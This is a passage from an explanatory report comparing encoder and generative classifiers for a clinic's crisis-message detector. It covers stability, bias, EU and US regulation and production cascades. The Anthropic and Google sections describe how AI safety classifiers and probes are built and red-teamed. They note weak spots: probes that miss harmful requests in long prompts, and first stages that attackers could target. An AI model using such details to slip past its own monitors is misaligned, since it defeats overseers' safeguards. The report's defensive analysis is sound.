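The best argument for written reasons is that they can be checked against the message, even if they don't faithfully describe how the model reached its score. A nurse who reads a flagged message mainly needs to know whether the patient is in danger. If the reason quotes the message and names a rule, software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the message, and the nurse can judge whether they meet the rule. If they do, the flag was justified, whatever caused it. Words highlighted by an encoder don't connect the message to a rule.

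A clinic can add such reasons to an encoder's flags by sending only the flagged messages to a generative model. At the prices used earlier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, this would cost about $4 a day for 1,445 messages. The reasons could justify a flag but could not explain the encoder's score, because a different model wrote them.

This kind of check covers only flagged messages, so it can't reveal missed crises. A reason can also pass because it is accurate, even if it leaves out the sentence that matters. And if a model is quicker to flag one group of patients than another, every reason may pass without the check revealing the pattern.

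### Whether explanations help reviewers

Experiments on people who work with AI give mixed results. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted the areas that had influenced it than when they used the black-box system alone. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Another study found that explanations reduced overreliance on AI in some circumstances.

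Hatherley and colleagues also cite studies with contrary results. In one, explanations sometimes made people more inclined to accept the system's output without checking it. In another, people and AI together did worse with explanations than without. People trusted explanations that gave no information about the recommendation roughly as much as real ones. This result is a particular concern for generative models, which can write a fluent reason for a wrong verdict.

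The radiology result may not apply to short messages. Highlighting part of a complicated image helps a specialist see where to look, but highlighting two words in a ten-word message saves a nurse almost no reading. Highlighting would probably help more with a long hospital record.

A clinic could measure how explanations affect its own staff. It could give nurses messages whose correct labels it knows, including some that the model got wrong, and randomly show the model's label alone, with highlighted words, or with a written reason. The clinic would count how many wrong labels the nurses corrected in each group and how many correct ones they changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the share of errors corrected from 60% to 70%, it would need about 350 of the model's mistakes in each group.

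## Tests of stability and bias, and what the law requires

A clinic controls its crisis detector if it can repeat a past decision, predict what a change to the system will do, undo the change, and keep patients' messages on its own computers. Valdes Gonzalez argues that encoders give their owners more control because owners can save every version, go back to an old one and run it on site, while a provider can change a rented model at any time. Much of this difference comes from renting, since a clinic can also download an open generative model such as Qwen3.8-27B, keep its weights unchanged for years and run it on its own GPU.

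| | Encoder, run by the clinic | Open generative model, run by the clinic | Model rented from a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a decision | Yes, except for scores almost exactly at the threshold | Yes, with suitable server software | Usually, but without a guarantee |
| Predict the effect of a change | Only by testing each retrained version | Only by testing each new prompt | Only by testing, including for the provider's own changes |
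| Undo a change | Reload the old weights | Reload the old weights and prompt | Restore the old prompt, and the old model if the provider still offers it |
| Keep messages in-house | Yes, on ordinary computers | Yes, with a GPU | No |

### Repeating a decision

A generative model can give the same message different labels even at a temperature of zero, where it always takes the most probable token. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. A provider may also send successive requests to different GPUs, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out. The effect on token probabilities is tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and every later token then depends on that choice.

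*GYROval* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic". It also describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. When the lab used server software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on how requests are batched, all 1,000 answers were identical.

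Labels vary less than long answers do. Tang and Zheng cite a study in which 4 of 510 Jev labels (0.8%) changed when the researchers repeated identical requests. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored answers three times at temperature zero, and 94% of the scores were the same all three times. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) repeated a labelling task at temperature zero and got the same main label in 93 to 97% of cases.

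If 0.8% of the clinic's labels changed, about 780 messages a day would be labeled differently. The real number is probably much lower, because most of the clinic's messages are obviously harmless. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation had a significant effect on token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but a negligible one on those near 0 or 1.

Close decisions can be very unstable. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) audited Jev using 41,500 responses collected around the start of October 2026. One question offered a choice between eliminating one risk completely and reducing total harm by more. Across 250 requests with identical wording and option order, Jev chose the larger reduction 164 times and the other option 86 times. Borderline messages are also the most likely to lead to complaints, so an average such as 0.8% understates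 the problem for a clinic that has to defend a particular decision.

Asking a model to reason can add to the variation. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) had three models classify software tests three times each, and up to 25% of the labels differed between runs. For GPT-4o, a prompt that asked for reasoning but gave no examples led to at least twice as much disagreement as two other prompts.

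Rented models also differ considerably in how consistent their answers are from run to run. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had each of three models predict 340 people's answers to two survey questions ten times. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 to 0.98, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 and 0.77. A clinic can run the same test on its own messages in an afternoon.

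*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), the only one of these repeat-run studies to use mental health text, set temperatures above zero. It labelled distorted patterns of thinking, and the kappa between runs ranged from 0.78 for GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.52 for GPT-4o at 0.7. GPT-5 users can't set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). In that study, GPT-5's overall success rate stayed near 96% in three runs even though the number of valid results varied for 10 of the 43 requirements, so a stable average doesn't rule out changes in individual cases.

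Rounding can also shift an encoder's score slightly, but an encoder runs only once per message and doesn't pick tokens, so only a message almost exactly at the threshold could get a different label. A clinic with its own generative model can make it nearly as stable by using software whose results don't depend on the batch. It can also save each answer and reuse it when the same message comes up again, as *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) suggests. Saving answers works with a rented model too, although a saved answer only records the system's decision and doesn't let anyone test the reason for it.

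### Changing the instructions

A clinic can edit a prompt quickly, but it can't easily predict which labels will change. In *Historical Backtesting*, identical reruns agreed with a kappa of 0.90 to 0.95, while a paraphrased prompt agreed with the original at only 0.68 to 0.72. When the researchers replaced the label names with neutral codes but kept the definitions, agreement fell to 0.55–0.57, and the model never used one of the codes. The model had evidently relied on the meaning of the names as well as the definitions.

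Typed decision models have the same weakness. Tang and Zheng describe a test that swapped the names "yes" and "no" between two definitions. After the swap, the chance that Jev ranked a true case above a false one fell from 81.5% to 58.1%, where guessing gives 50%. In the same study, changing the option names reversed 19.5% of one schema-conditioned encoder's decisions and 76.9% of another's. An ordinary fine-tuned encoder never receives the names of its labels, so renaming them can't change its decisions. The weakness therefore comes from reading instructions, and small models that read them have it too.

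Negation causes even larger changes. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (January 2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas and asked them to agree or disagree with a proposal such as "They should override the refusal" or its opposite, "They should not override the refusal". Agreeing with the first or disagreeing with the second counted as support for the action. A consistent model should support the action about equally often in both versions.

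Four small open models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, rejected the statement that the action should be taken 76% of the time and the statement that it should not be taken 77% of the time, so they mostly rejected whatever statement they received. Commercial models were more stable, but adding "not" reduced agreement among all the models from 73% to 59%. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce this sensitivity to wording, so a clinic that only repeated identical requests would never notice it. Reasoning helped, and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive than the ordinary one.

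These figures overstate the problem somewhat. Someone who thinks an action is optional can reject both "should" and "should not", and human coders found that the scoring overcounted support by 38%. Elkins and Chun also tested opinions about dilemmas, not obedience to instructions, so their study doesn't measure how often a model would misread "Do not flag messages about past crises". A clinic can test this by writing the rule both ways and comparing the labels.

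Irrelevant details can also affect an answer. Imperatrice and colleagues told Jev the sum of two dice, then asked it to choose a shoplifter's sentence on a scale from three to nine months. The average sentence was 6.3 months when the sum was 2 and 6.8 months when it was 12. The effect was larger in an earlier experiment with legal professionals, who gave sentences 2.5 months longer after rolling a 9 than after rolling a 3, compared with a difference of 0.3 months for Jev.

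The order of the options had a larger effect. In the question about reducing risk, Jev chose the larger reduction in harm 99.6% of the time when that option came second, but 65.6% when it came first. In another question, describing the same outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the probability Jev gave the risky option by about 34 percentage points, although its choice hardly ever changed. In a reworded version of that question, the same change lowered the probability. A clinic that applies a threshold to the probabilities could therefore flag different messages after an edit that seemed harmless when only the verdicts were tested.

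More generally, text under review can influence any model that follows instructions, because the model reads the text and its instructions together.

### Retraining an encoder

An encoder has no prompt to reword, but retraining it can also change its behavior unexpectedly. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the MNLI sentence pairs, changing only the random starting weights of the linear head and the order of the examples. All 100 versions were 83.6 to 84.8% accurate on ordinary test pairs. The researchers then tested each version on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66%.

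The likely reason is that the models from different training runs rely to different degrees on surface cues such as word overlap. A clinic's usual test set might not reveal this difference. Training can also fail, as it did for one of the three PubMedBERT runs in *MERLIN-DDx*.

A classifier that relies on surface cues can raise false alarms about particular groups. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied an abusive-comment classifier that gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the abusive comments in its training data but only 0.5% of all comments, so the classifier learned to treat the word as a sign of abuse. Adding harmless comments with such words to the training data reduced the problem. That classifier was older and simpler than BERT, but an encoder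 learns from the same kind of imbalance. If a clinic's training data contained many crisis messages from transgender patients and few ordinary ones, its encoder could flag a question about a hormone prescription as a crisis.

For either kind of model, the clinic can check a change by running the old and new versions on the same labelled messages and reading every case where they differ. Overall scores may not show these differences. If both versions find 450 of 500 crises but their mistakes are unrelated, the new version would miss 45 crises that the old one found and find 45 that the old one missed, while recall stayed at 90%.

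### Changes by the provider

A clinic that dislikes the result of retraining its encoder can reload the old one within minutes. If it rents a model, it can restore its old prompt but depends on the provider for the old model. Providers retire models, and Tang and Zheng warn that a hosted model may change while its name stays the same. They had no evidence about how Jev's behaviour differs between versions.

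A newer model can be worse than its predecessor at a particular task. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) had models rate users' states several times and found that one group of ratings was much less repeatable with Gemini 2.5 Flash than with the older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

*Log Probability Tracking* describes a way to detect unannounced changes to a model. The user regularly sends the same short prompt, which can be a single letter, and records the token probabilities. These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, as the paper shows with two weeks of data from GPT-4.1, so one unusual result proves little. The method therefore tests whether two sets of results could come from the same distribution. It needs token probabilities, which Anthropic doesn't provide and OpenAI restricts.

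The clinic can instead rerun a fixed set of labelled messages each week, which also shows whether a change matters for its own task. With 100 real crises in the set, the clinic would notice a fall in recall from 90% to 70% but could easily miss a fall to 85%.

### Keeping messages in-house

Small models make it easy to keep patients' messages in-house, but they can also run on outside servers. Valdes Gonzalez lists privacy among the advantages of encoders because they can run on site, yet the encoders in that study ran on Google's cloud. An open generative model offers the same privacy as an encoder if the clinic owns the machine, but it needs a GPU. In the earlier example, renting a GPU cost $74 a day, and hosting an encoder cost $10.

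A clinic with an in-house detector may still send flagged messages to a commercial model to get a written reason for each flag. The provider then receives far fewer messages than if it screened all of them, but they are the clinic's most sensitive ones.

### Audits for bias

Bias tests usually change a person's name or stated group and keep everything else the same. Imperatrice and colleagues used 25,000 of their 41,500 responses for such a test. They asked Jev to recommend an opening price for a car buyer, a 30-year-old bank analyst in a wealthy part of Chicago. They varied the buyer's name, using 125 names typical of White, Black and Hispanic women and men, and in half of the requests they also stated the buyer's ethnicity and gender.

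The average prices for the six groups were within $11 of one another when only names indicated the group and within $20 when the request stated it, on a scale that covered $2,145. When Black and Hispanic buyers were compared with White buyers, the only statistically clear difference was that Black buyers got a price $12.30 lower when the request stated their group. This is encouraging, but a single scenario about car prices can't show whether Jev recognises a crisis equally well in messages from different groups.

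Tests of this kind can also miss bias that depends on less obvious clues, such as occupation or writing style. Cyberey and colleagues found such bias by testing internal vectors. When they changed the input text in a different way, they also detected some of the bias that their first text test had missed, so the bias found by the internal test was probably real.

The most important question for a crisis detector is whether it misses more crises in one group than in another. To answer it, the clinic in the earlier example would need to label 20,000 random messages from each group, at a cost of about $20,000 per group. None of the audits described here compared an encoder with a generative model on the same messages, so they don't show which kind is fairer.

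### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Most duties under the EU's AI Act depend on how people use a system, and the duties for "high-risk" systems are the same for an encoder and a generative model. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage. Annex I lists EU product laws, including the one on medical devices. A crisis detector could be high-risk under either annex, depending on its intended purpose, while an ordinary spam filter would not be.

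In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For products under Annex I, which include medical devices according to the law firm Cooley, they apply from 2 August 2028. A system in use before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A clinic that installs a detector in early 2027 and replaces the model a year later may therefore bring the detector under the Act.

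**Logging.** Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and users must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's summary of Article 26. Both kinds of model can meet this duty, since software can easily save each message, score, threshold and version. If the clinic rents the model, though, its only record of the version is the name the provider reports, which may not change when the model does. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that technical logs aren't enough where people and AI work together, because many failures happen in the handover between them. On that view, the clinic should also record who read each alert and what they did.

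**Human oversight.** *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that Article 14 requires the people overseeing a system to be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to stop the system and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Written reasons, whether from the detector or a second model, can help nurses interpret the output, but only if they don't make nurses less critical of it.

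Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. This is easier when the model's weights are frozen, whether it is a small classifier or a large generative model. If a provider changes a rented model, the stated accuracy may no longer be correct. The Act also requires robustness, but Elkins and Chun point out that it doesn't define robustness to changes in wording. Technical standards should eventually fill in such details. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

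Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a detector that is high-risk only as a medical device falls outside it. The decision must also affect the person significantly and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or rights. The July 2026 changes left Article 86's start date at 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear when the right takes effect.

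To meet the duty, a clinic could explain that its system flagged a message for possible suicide risk, which words raised the score, and that a nurse then decided to call. It doesn't have to account for every calculation. This explanation is easiest to give with a logistic regression. With an encoder or an open generative model, the clinic can run attribution tests on the exact version that flagged the message, even months later. It can't run them on a rented model that the provider has since retired, and a reason the model wrote at the time may not describe the real cause.

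The law distinguishes between the two kinds of model in certification. Some high-risk systems need approval from an independent body, and the July 2026 regulation gives those bodies separate codes for ordinary machine learning on text and for generative AI. Developers of these systems will need a body with the code for their kind of model, and it is too early to know whether bodies with one code will be harder to find than bodies with the other.

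The same regulation makes bias audits easier by allowing clinics and developers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies to these systems. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Where such a decision is allowed, Article 15 entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic behind it. As the research programme AlgoSoc points out, the AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where the GDPR doesn't provide one.

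If nurses read every flagged message, a person decides about those patients. But nobody reads the other messages, so a patient whose crisis the system missed might argue that the software alone decided not to respond. Even for flagged messages, a nurse who nearly always follows the score may not count as the decision-maker. This follows the reasoning of a December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

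In February 2025 the court ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the person can understand, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. Publishing an encoder's weights would therefore not satisfy the GDPR, and a plausible explanation from a generative model might not either. The best evidence would be a saved copy of the model, the message and the settings, which the clinic can keep only if it controls the model.

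If the clinic sends messages to a model provider, the GDPR also requires a contract that limits what the provider may do with the data, and US health privacy law requires a similar agreement. Running the model in-house avoids the need for a contract with a model provider, but the clinic then has to secure the machine itself.

### US rules on changes to medical software

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Some software that advises clinicians does not count as a device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This gives developers a reason to provide explanations that clinicians can check.

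If software is a medical device, its developer generally needs the FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Such changes could include retraining an encoder, rewriting a prompt, moving a threshold or switching to a newer generative model.

Since December 2022, US law has let developers of medical devices get planned changes approved in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". FDA guidance from December 2024 asks developers of AI devices to describe each planned change, how they will test it, and its benefits and risks. Retraining an encoder every six months on new labels suits such a plan well, because the developer can set the procedure and the minimum recall beforehand. A developer could write a similar plan for an open generative model. With a rented model, the developer can't describe an update that the provider hasn't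 announced, so the developer would need a contract that guarantees a fixed version and enough notice to test the next one.

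## Measurements from systems in production

Benchmarks leave out many of the things that determine whether a classifier is usable, such as how long people will wait for a message to go through. Several companies have published figures, including delays and costs, from systems that screen real traffic. These companies chose what to measure and publish, and they were usually assessing their own products.

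### Airbnb's comparison

Airbnb uses a classifier to check content against its rule on pricing and payment transparency before publishing it. The classifier handles thousands of requests a minute and must return a score within 200 milliseconds. Each false alarm blocks legitimate content. Gibson and Elmalaha used this task in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* (November 2026) to compare a model they had fine-tuned with open and commercial models they only prompted.

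The fine-tuned model was Gemma4-E2B, a small open generative model with 2 billion "effective" parameters, a count that leaves out some large lookup tables. Gibson and Elmalaha trained it on hundreds of thousands of Airbnb's examples and used its token probabilities as a score instead of having it write a verdict. They tested every model on 10,000 other examples, weighted, presumably, to reflect real traffic.

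Fine-tuning raised Gemma's F1 from 0.563 to 0.902. Its median delay was 35 milliseconds, and 99% of its answers arrived within about 85 milliseconds. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a median delay of about 900 milliseconds even when set to reason very little, and their slowest answers took several seconds. More reasoning didn't noticeably improve their accuracy. With a prompt of about 400 words, GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.88. A 2,700-word prompt with worked examples and common false alarms raised the commercial generative models' scores by one to three points, enough to roughly match the fine-tuned Gemma. Gemma's advantage over the best large models was therefore speed and cost more than accuracy.

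Models that were fast enough for Airbnb gained little from the longer prompt. Among those that answered within 100 milliseconds without fine-tuning, Jev, the typed decision model, was the most accurate, but it was still much less accurate than the fine-tuned Gemma.

At Airbnb's traffic of thousands of requests a minute, the leading commercial models cost about 100 times as much as the single GPU that ran Gemma. The ratio depends on traffic, and Gibson and Elmalaha put the break-even point at 15 to 30 requests a minute. The earlier calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 put it at 24,000 messages a day, or about 17 a minute, which is within that range. The clinic's 100,000 messages a day average 69 a minute. If they cost about as much to process as Airbnb's requests, a leading commercial model would cost the clinic two to five times as much as a GPU.

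Cheaper commercial models change the result for a small user. At Airbnb's volume, Jev and GPT-6 Luna cost nearly five times as much as the GPU. If that volume is 3,000 requests a minute, the GPU is cheaper only above about 600 requests a minute, so the clinic would save money by using either commercial model.

The comparison assumes a larger discount for repeated instructions than Airbnb received, which favors the commercial models. But it covers only the cost of running the models. At the clinic's rate of one dollar per label, 200,000 labels would cost $200,000, though Airbnb may get its labels much more cheaply from moderation work it already does. A service that must run before publication would also need a spare GPU in case the first one failed.

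The accuracy comparison slightly favors the fine-tuned model. Gibson and Elmalaha report the best F1 at any threshold for models that return a score, but they had to judge most commercial models on a single fixed verdict. This might explain part of the fine-tuned model's two-point lead over GPT-6.1 Sol with the short prompt. It probably doesn't affect the broader result, because the models ranked in nearly the same order on other measures. The best F1 also doesn't show how much recall the model would lose at the stricter threshold Airbnb would probably choose to limit false alarms.

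The test labels probably came from the same process as the training labels, which would have favoured the fine-tuned model, as in the medical comparisons. The study also covers only one task, at a company that was evaluating a model built with its own software. Although the examples came from a live product, the F1 scores come from stored data and don't show whether users were better off.

The winning model was also generative, about five times the size of ModernBERT-large, and Gibson and Elmalaha report no results for an encoder. Their study is good evidence for training a small model when labels are plentiful, but it doesn't show which architecture to train. Cunha and colleagues' results suggest that an encoder might have performed almost as well at even lower cost.

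### The cost of a cascade

Airbnb's classifier handles every request alone. Other companies use a cascade, in which a cheap model checks everything and passes doubtful cases to a more expensive one. The average cost per message is

c1 + p × c2

where c1 is the cost of the first model, c2 the cost of the second, and p the share of messages that the first model passes on. In the clinic example, hosting an encoder costs $10 a day and sending every message to Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs $304. If the encoder passes on 10% of messages, the cascade costs 10 + 0.1 × 304, or about $40 a day.

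A cascade costs less than using the second model alone if p, the share of messages the first model passes on, is below 1 − c1/c2, where c1 and c2 are the two models' costs per message. If the first model costs a third as much as the second, the cascade saves money as long as the first model passes on fewer than two-thirds of messages.

The share of inputs that the small model passes to the large one varies greatly. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) put an encoder with 147 million parameters in front of a guard model with 8 billion and tested the pair on a safety benchmark. At one setting, the encoder passed on 43% of users' prompts and the pair reached an F1 of 77.4. At another, it passed on 62% and the pair reached 81.1. If compute is proportional to the number of parameters, those settings use about 45% and 64% as much as the large model alone. Real traffic usually contains more easy cases than a benchmark,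 so a live system can often pass on a much smaller share.

Savings may be smaller in production than in offline tests. *CascadeRec* (2026) describes a content recommendation cascade that its developers compared with their previous system on live traffic for over a month. In offline tests, the cascade used 40 to 50% fewer of the expensive model's tokens than a system that sent every request to that model. The live system cost only about 10% less than its predecessor. The two figures have different baselines, and the live figure also reflects other changes the developers launched at the same time, so neither shows how much the cascade itself saved in production.

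### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic screens conversations with Claude for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its 2025 design, one classifier checked the user's message and another checked Claude's reply. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these two classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%, while the current design adds about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) explains how the company reduced the overhead.

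They began with a single classifier that reads each reply together with the message that prompted it. This worked better than the 2025 design but cost 50% more. They then built a cascade of two fine-tuned generative models, the first about a third as expensive as the second. About 10% of traffic reached the second model, so the formula gives a total cost of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of using the second model alone. The first model accounted for 77% of that total, so passing on fewer conversations would have saved little, and further savings had to come from a cheaper first stage.

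The first stage, which needed less computation, was a probe, the kind of linear classifier Na used to study guard models. Its inputs are activations, the internal vectors Claude has already produced while processing the conversation, so it adds very little computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs 8 billion.

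A probe that scores a reply as Claude writes it takes little compute to run but is tricky to train, because each training label covers a whole conversation while the probe has to score every token. Harmful conversations often begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly giving those opening words a low score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word couldn't cause a flag.

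In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe's raw score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The combination worked better than either alone because the two made different mistakes.

Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in shadow mode, meaning that it classified real traffic but didn't act on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second model, and the system flagged 0.05%. If the first stage uses almost no compute, the formula gives about 0.055 times the second model's compute, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

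| System | Computing cost, 2025 design = 100 | Share of real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, run again | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for message and reply | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two generative models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost figures are consistent, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%, close to the published 1%. But that 1% applies to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0, a large and expensive model, and the same safeguards would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper one. Newer models and better software also account for a good part of the savings, since they alone made the second-stage classifier cost a third as much as the earlier single classifier.

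The improvement in false alarms is less clear. Anthropic says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the original 2025 study. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the old design again, it flagged only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the reduction about a third. The final system also flagged more traffic than either of the two intermediate versions. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged, including any that were harmful, but nearly all traffic is harmless, so the false-positive rate can't be much higher. At the same rate, the clinic would have at most about 50 false alarms a day.

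Recall on real traffic is unknown. Anthropic instead tested the safeguards by having people try to get past them. The testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier cascade. At the earlier cascade's rate, they would have found 1.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is weak evidence of an improvement.

A probe wouldn't save as much computation for a clinic whose patients write to nurses. Anthropic's probe adds little computation only because Claude is already processing the conversation, while the clinic would have to run a generative model on every message to produce the activations. An encoder is a more natural first stage for that clinic. If patients write to a chatbot that the clinic runs on an open model, the clinic could train a probe on that model. If the clinic rents access to a model instead, the provider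 is unlikely to share the activations.

### Errors in the first stage

A cascade's first stage can raise many false alarms because each one leads only to a second check. If the clinic's encoder passes on 10,000 messages a day, including 490 of the 500 crises, the other 9,510 are false alarms. Claude could check those for about $29, while nurses would need 317 hours, costing about $19,000. The clinic can therefore set the encoder's threshold much lower than it could if every flag went to a nurse.

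The second model never receives the ten crises that the encoder clears, so it cannot catch them. If Claude recognises 90% of the crises it receives, the cascade finds 441 of the 500, compared with 450 if Claude received everything. In the earlier example, one missed crisis was as bad as 100 false alarms at $2 each, or $200. By that measure, the nine extra misses cost $1,800 a day, while the cascade saves only $264 a day on the model.

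The encoder also removes some of Claude's false alarms. With a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude would raise 995 false alarms if it read every message. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the cascade would raise about 95, which would save another $1,800 of nurses' time and cancel out the cost of the misses. The models would probably make many of the same mistakes, which would reduce both the saving and the cost of the misses. The clinic can measure the overlap by running both models on the same labelled messages.

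In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes performed slightly better than its strongest classifier alone. They think the weaker model screened out more false alarms than true cases. They warn that the advantage may disappear if people deliberately look for requests that the first stage clears.

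*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system clears a request if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends everything in between to a prompted generative model. Letting the probe flag requests as well as clear them saves more computing, but it also means that the generative model never checks the probe's most confident false alarms.

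Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade that passed about 8% of requests from a probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either model alone. They also report that a cascade can beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. These results come from test sets that the researchers assembled, although Google used the findings when it deployed probes in Gemini.

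In the same study, a simple probe trained on short texts missed 14% of harmful requests in short prompts but 99% in very long ones. If it were the first stage of a cascade, almost none of the harmful requests in very long prompts would reach the stronger model. A better-designed probe, also trained only on short texts, missed 3% of those requests. A clinic that trains its encoder on short messages should therefore test it on long ones before letting it clear them.

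### DoorDash's chat moderation

*SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes how DoorDash, a food delivery company, screens chat messages between customers and couriers for abuse before delivering them. At first, a free moderation service cleared about 90% of messages, a fast generative model checked the rest, and a more precise one judged the few that still looked unsafe. After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million data points and used them to train a small classifier that replaced the first two stages.

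In a talk of the same name that InfoQ published in August 2026, Pereira said the volume was over 4 million messages a day. Generative models took 2 to 10 seconds per call, too slow to check every message in a live chat. When the small classifier gives a message an "unsafe" score above 0.5, a generative model rates it on several scales, such as how threatening or profane it is. DoorDash then responds according to severity: it censors a swear word but may cancel the order after a serious threat.

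The company can measure the volume and the delays directly, but the published figures are hard to reconcile. The 2025 article says that the small classifier handles 99.8% of messages alone, which would leave about 8,000 a day for the generative model. The 2026 talk says only that the generative model receives less than 10%, or up to 400,000 a day. Pereira says that a small single-digit percentage of messages are unsafe. If that is right, the small classifier would have missed most of them if it passed on only 0.2%. More likely, the figures come from different periods or use different definitions of "unsafe".

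DoorDash's main result is that safety incidents caused by verbal abuse fell by roughly half. This is a more meaningful outcome than F1 because it concerns what happened to people. But it compares the periods before and after the launch without a control group, so other changes at the company could have contributed. The result also covers the whole system, including the option to cancel an order, so it can't show how much the classifier helped or whether another model would have done as well. Neither account gives the number of incidents, the length of the periods, or the classifier's recall or false-positive rate.

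Pereira describes one type of miss in detail, in which the small classifier didn't recognise abusive abbreviations and cleared them as safe. The generative model might have understood them, but it never received them. DoorDash learned about the problem from complaints, collected more examples and retrained the classifier, which it has now trained nine times. Developers of a crisis detector can't rely on complaints in the same way, because a patient whose message got no response may never make one.

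The first version of DoorDash's classifier took its unsafe examples from complaints. People complain mostly about very bad messages, so the classifier learned to separate extreme abuse from ordinary chat and gave few scores in between. DoorDash then used the moderation service to add examples of intermediate severity. A clinic that trains a detector only on crises that led to an emergency call could have the same problem.

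DoorDash lets its staff test a new prompt or model on past messages before using it. Pereira recommends testing on about 1,000 examples, because people asked to label more start answering carelessly. That is enough to catch an obvious mistake, but if 1% of messages are unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about ten unsafe ones. In a later talk, *After It Works*, Pereira says that the company judges the system by the fall in incidents instead of model accuracy, and that it uses the generative model's outputs to retrain the small classifier, a form of distillation.

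### Missed cases and abandoned projects

Companies can check their false alarms much more easily than their misses. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that a platform can estimate precision by labelling a random sample of what it flagged. To estimate recall, it has to search the content it didn't flag, where violations may be as rare as one in 1,000. At that rate, measuring the share of missed violations to within 20% would require labelling about 96,000 messages, which would take 1,600 hours at one a minute. This is probably why Anthropic and DoorDash report no recall on real traffic.

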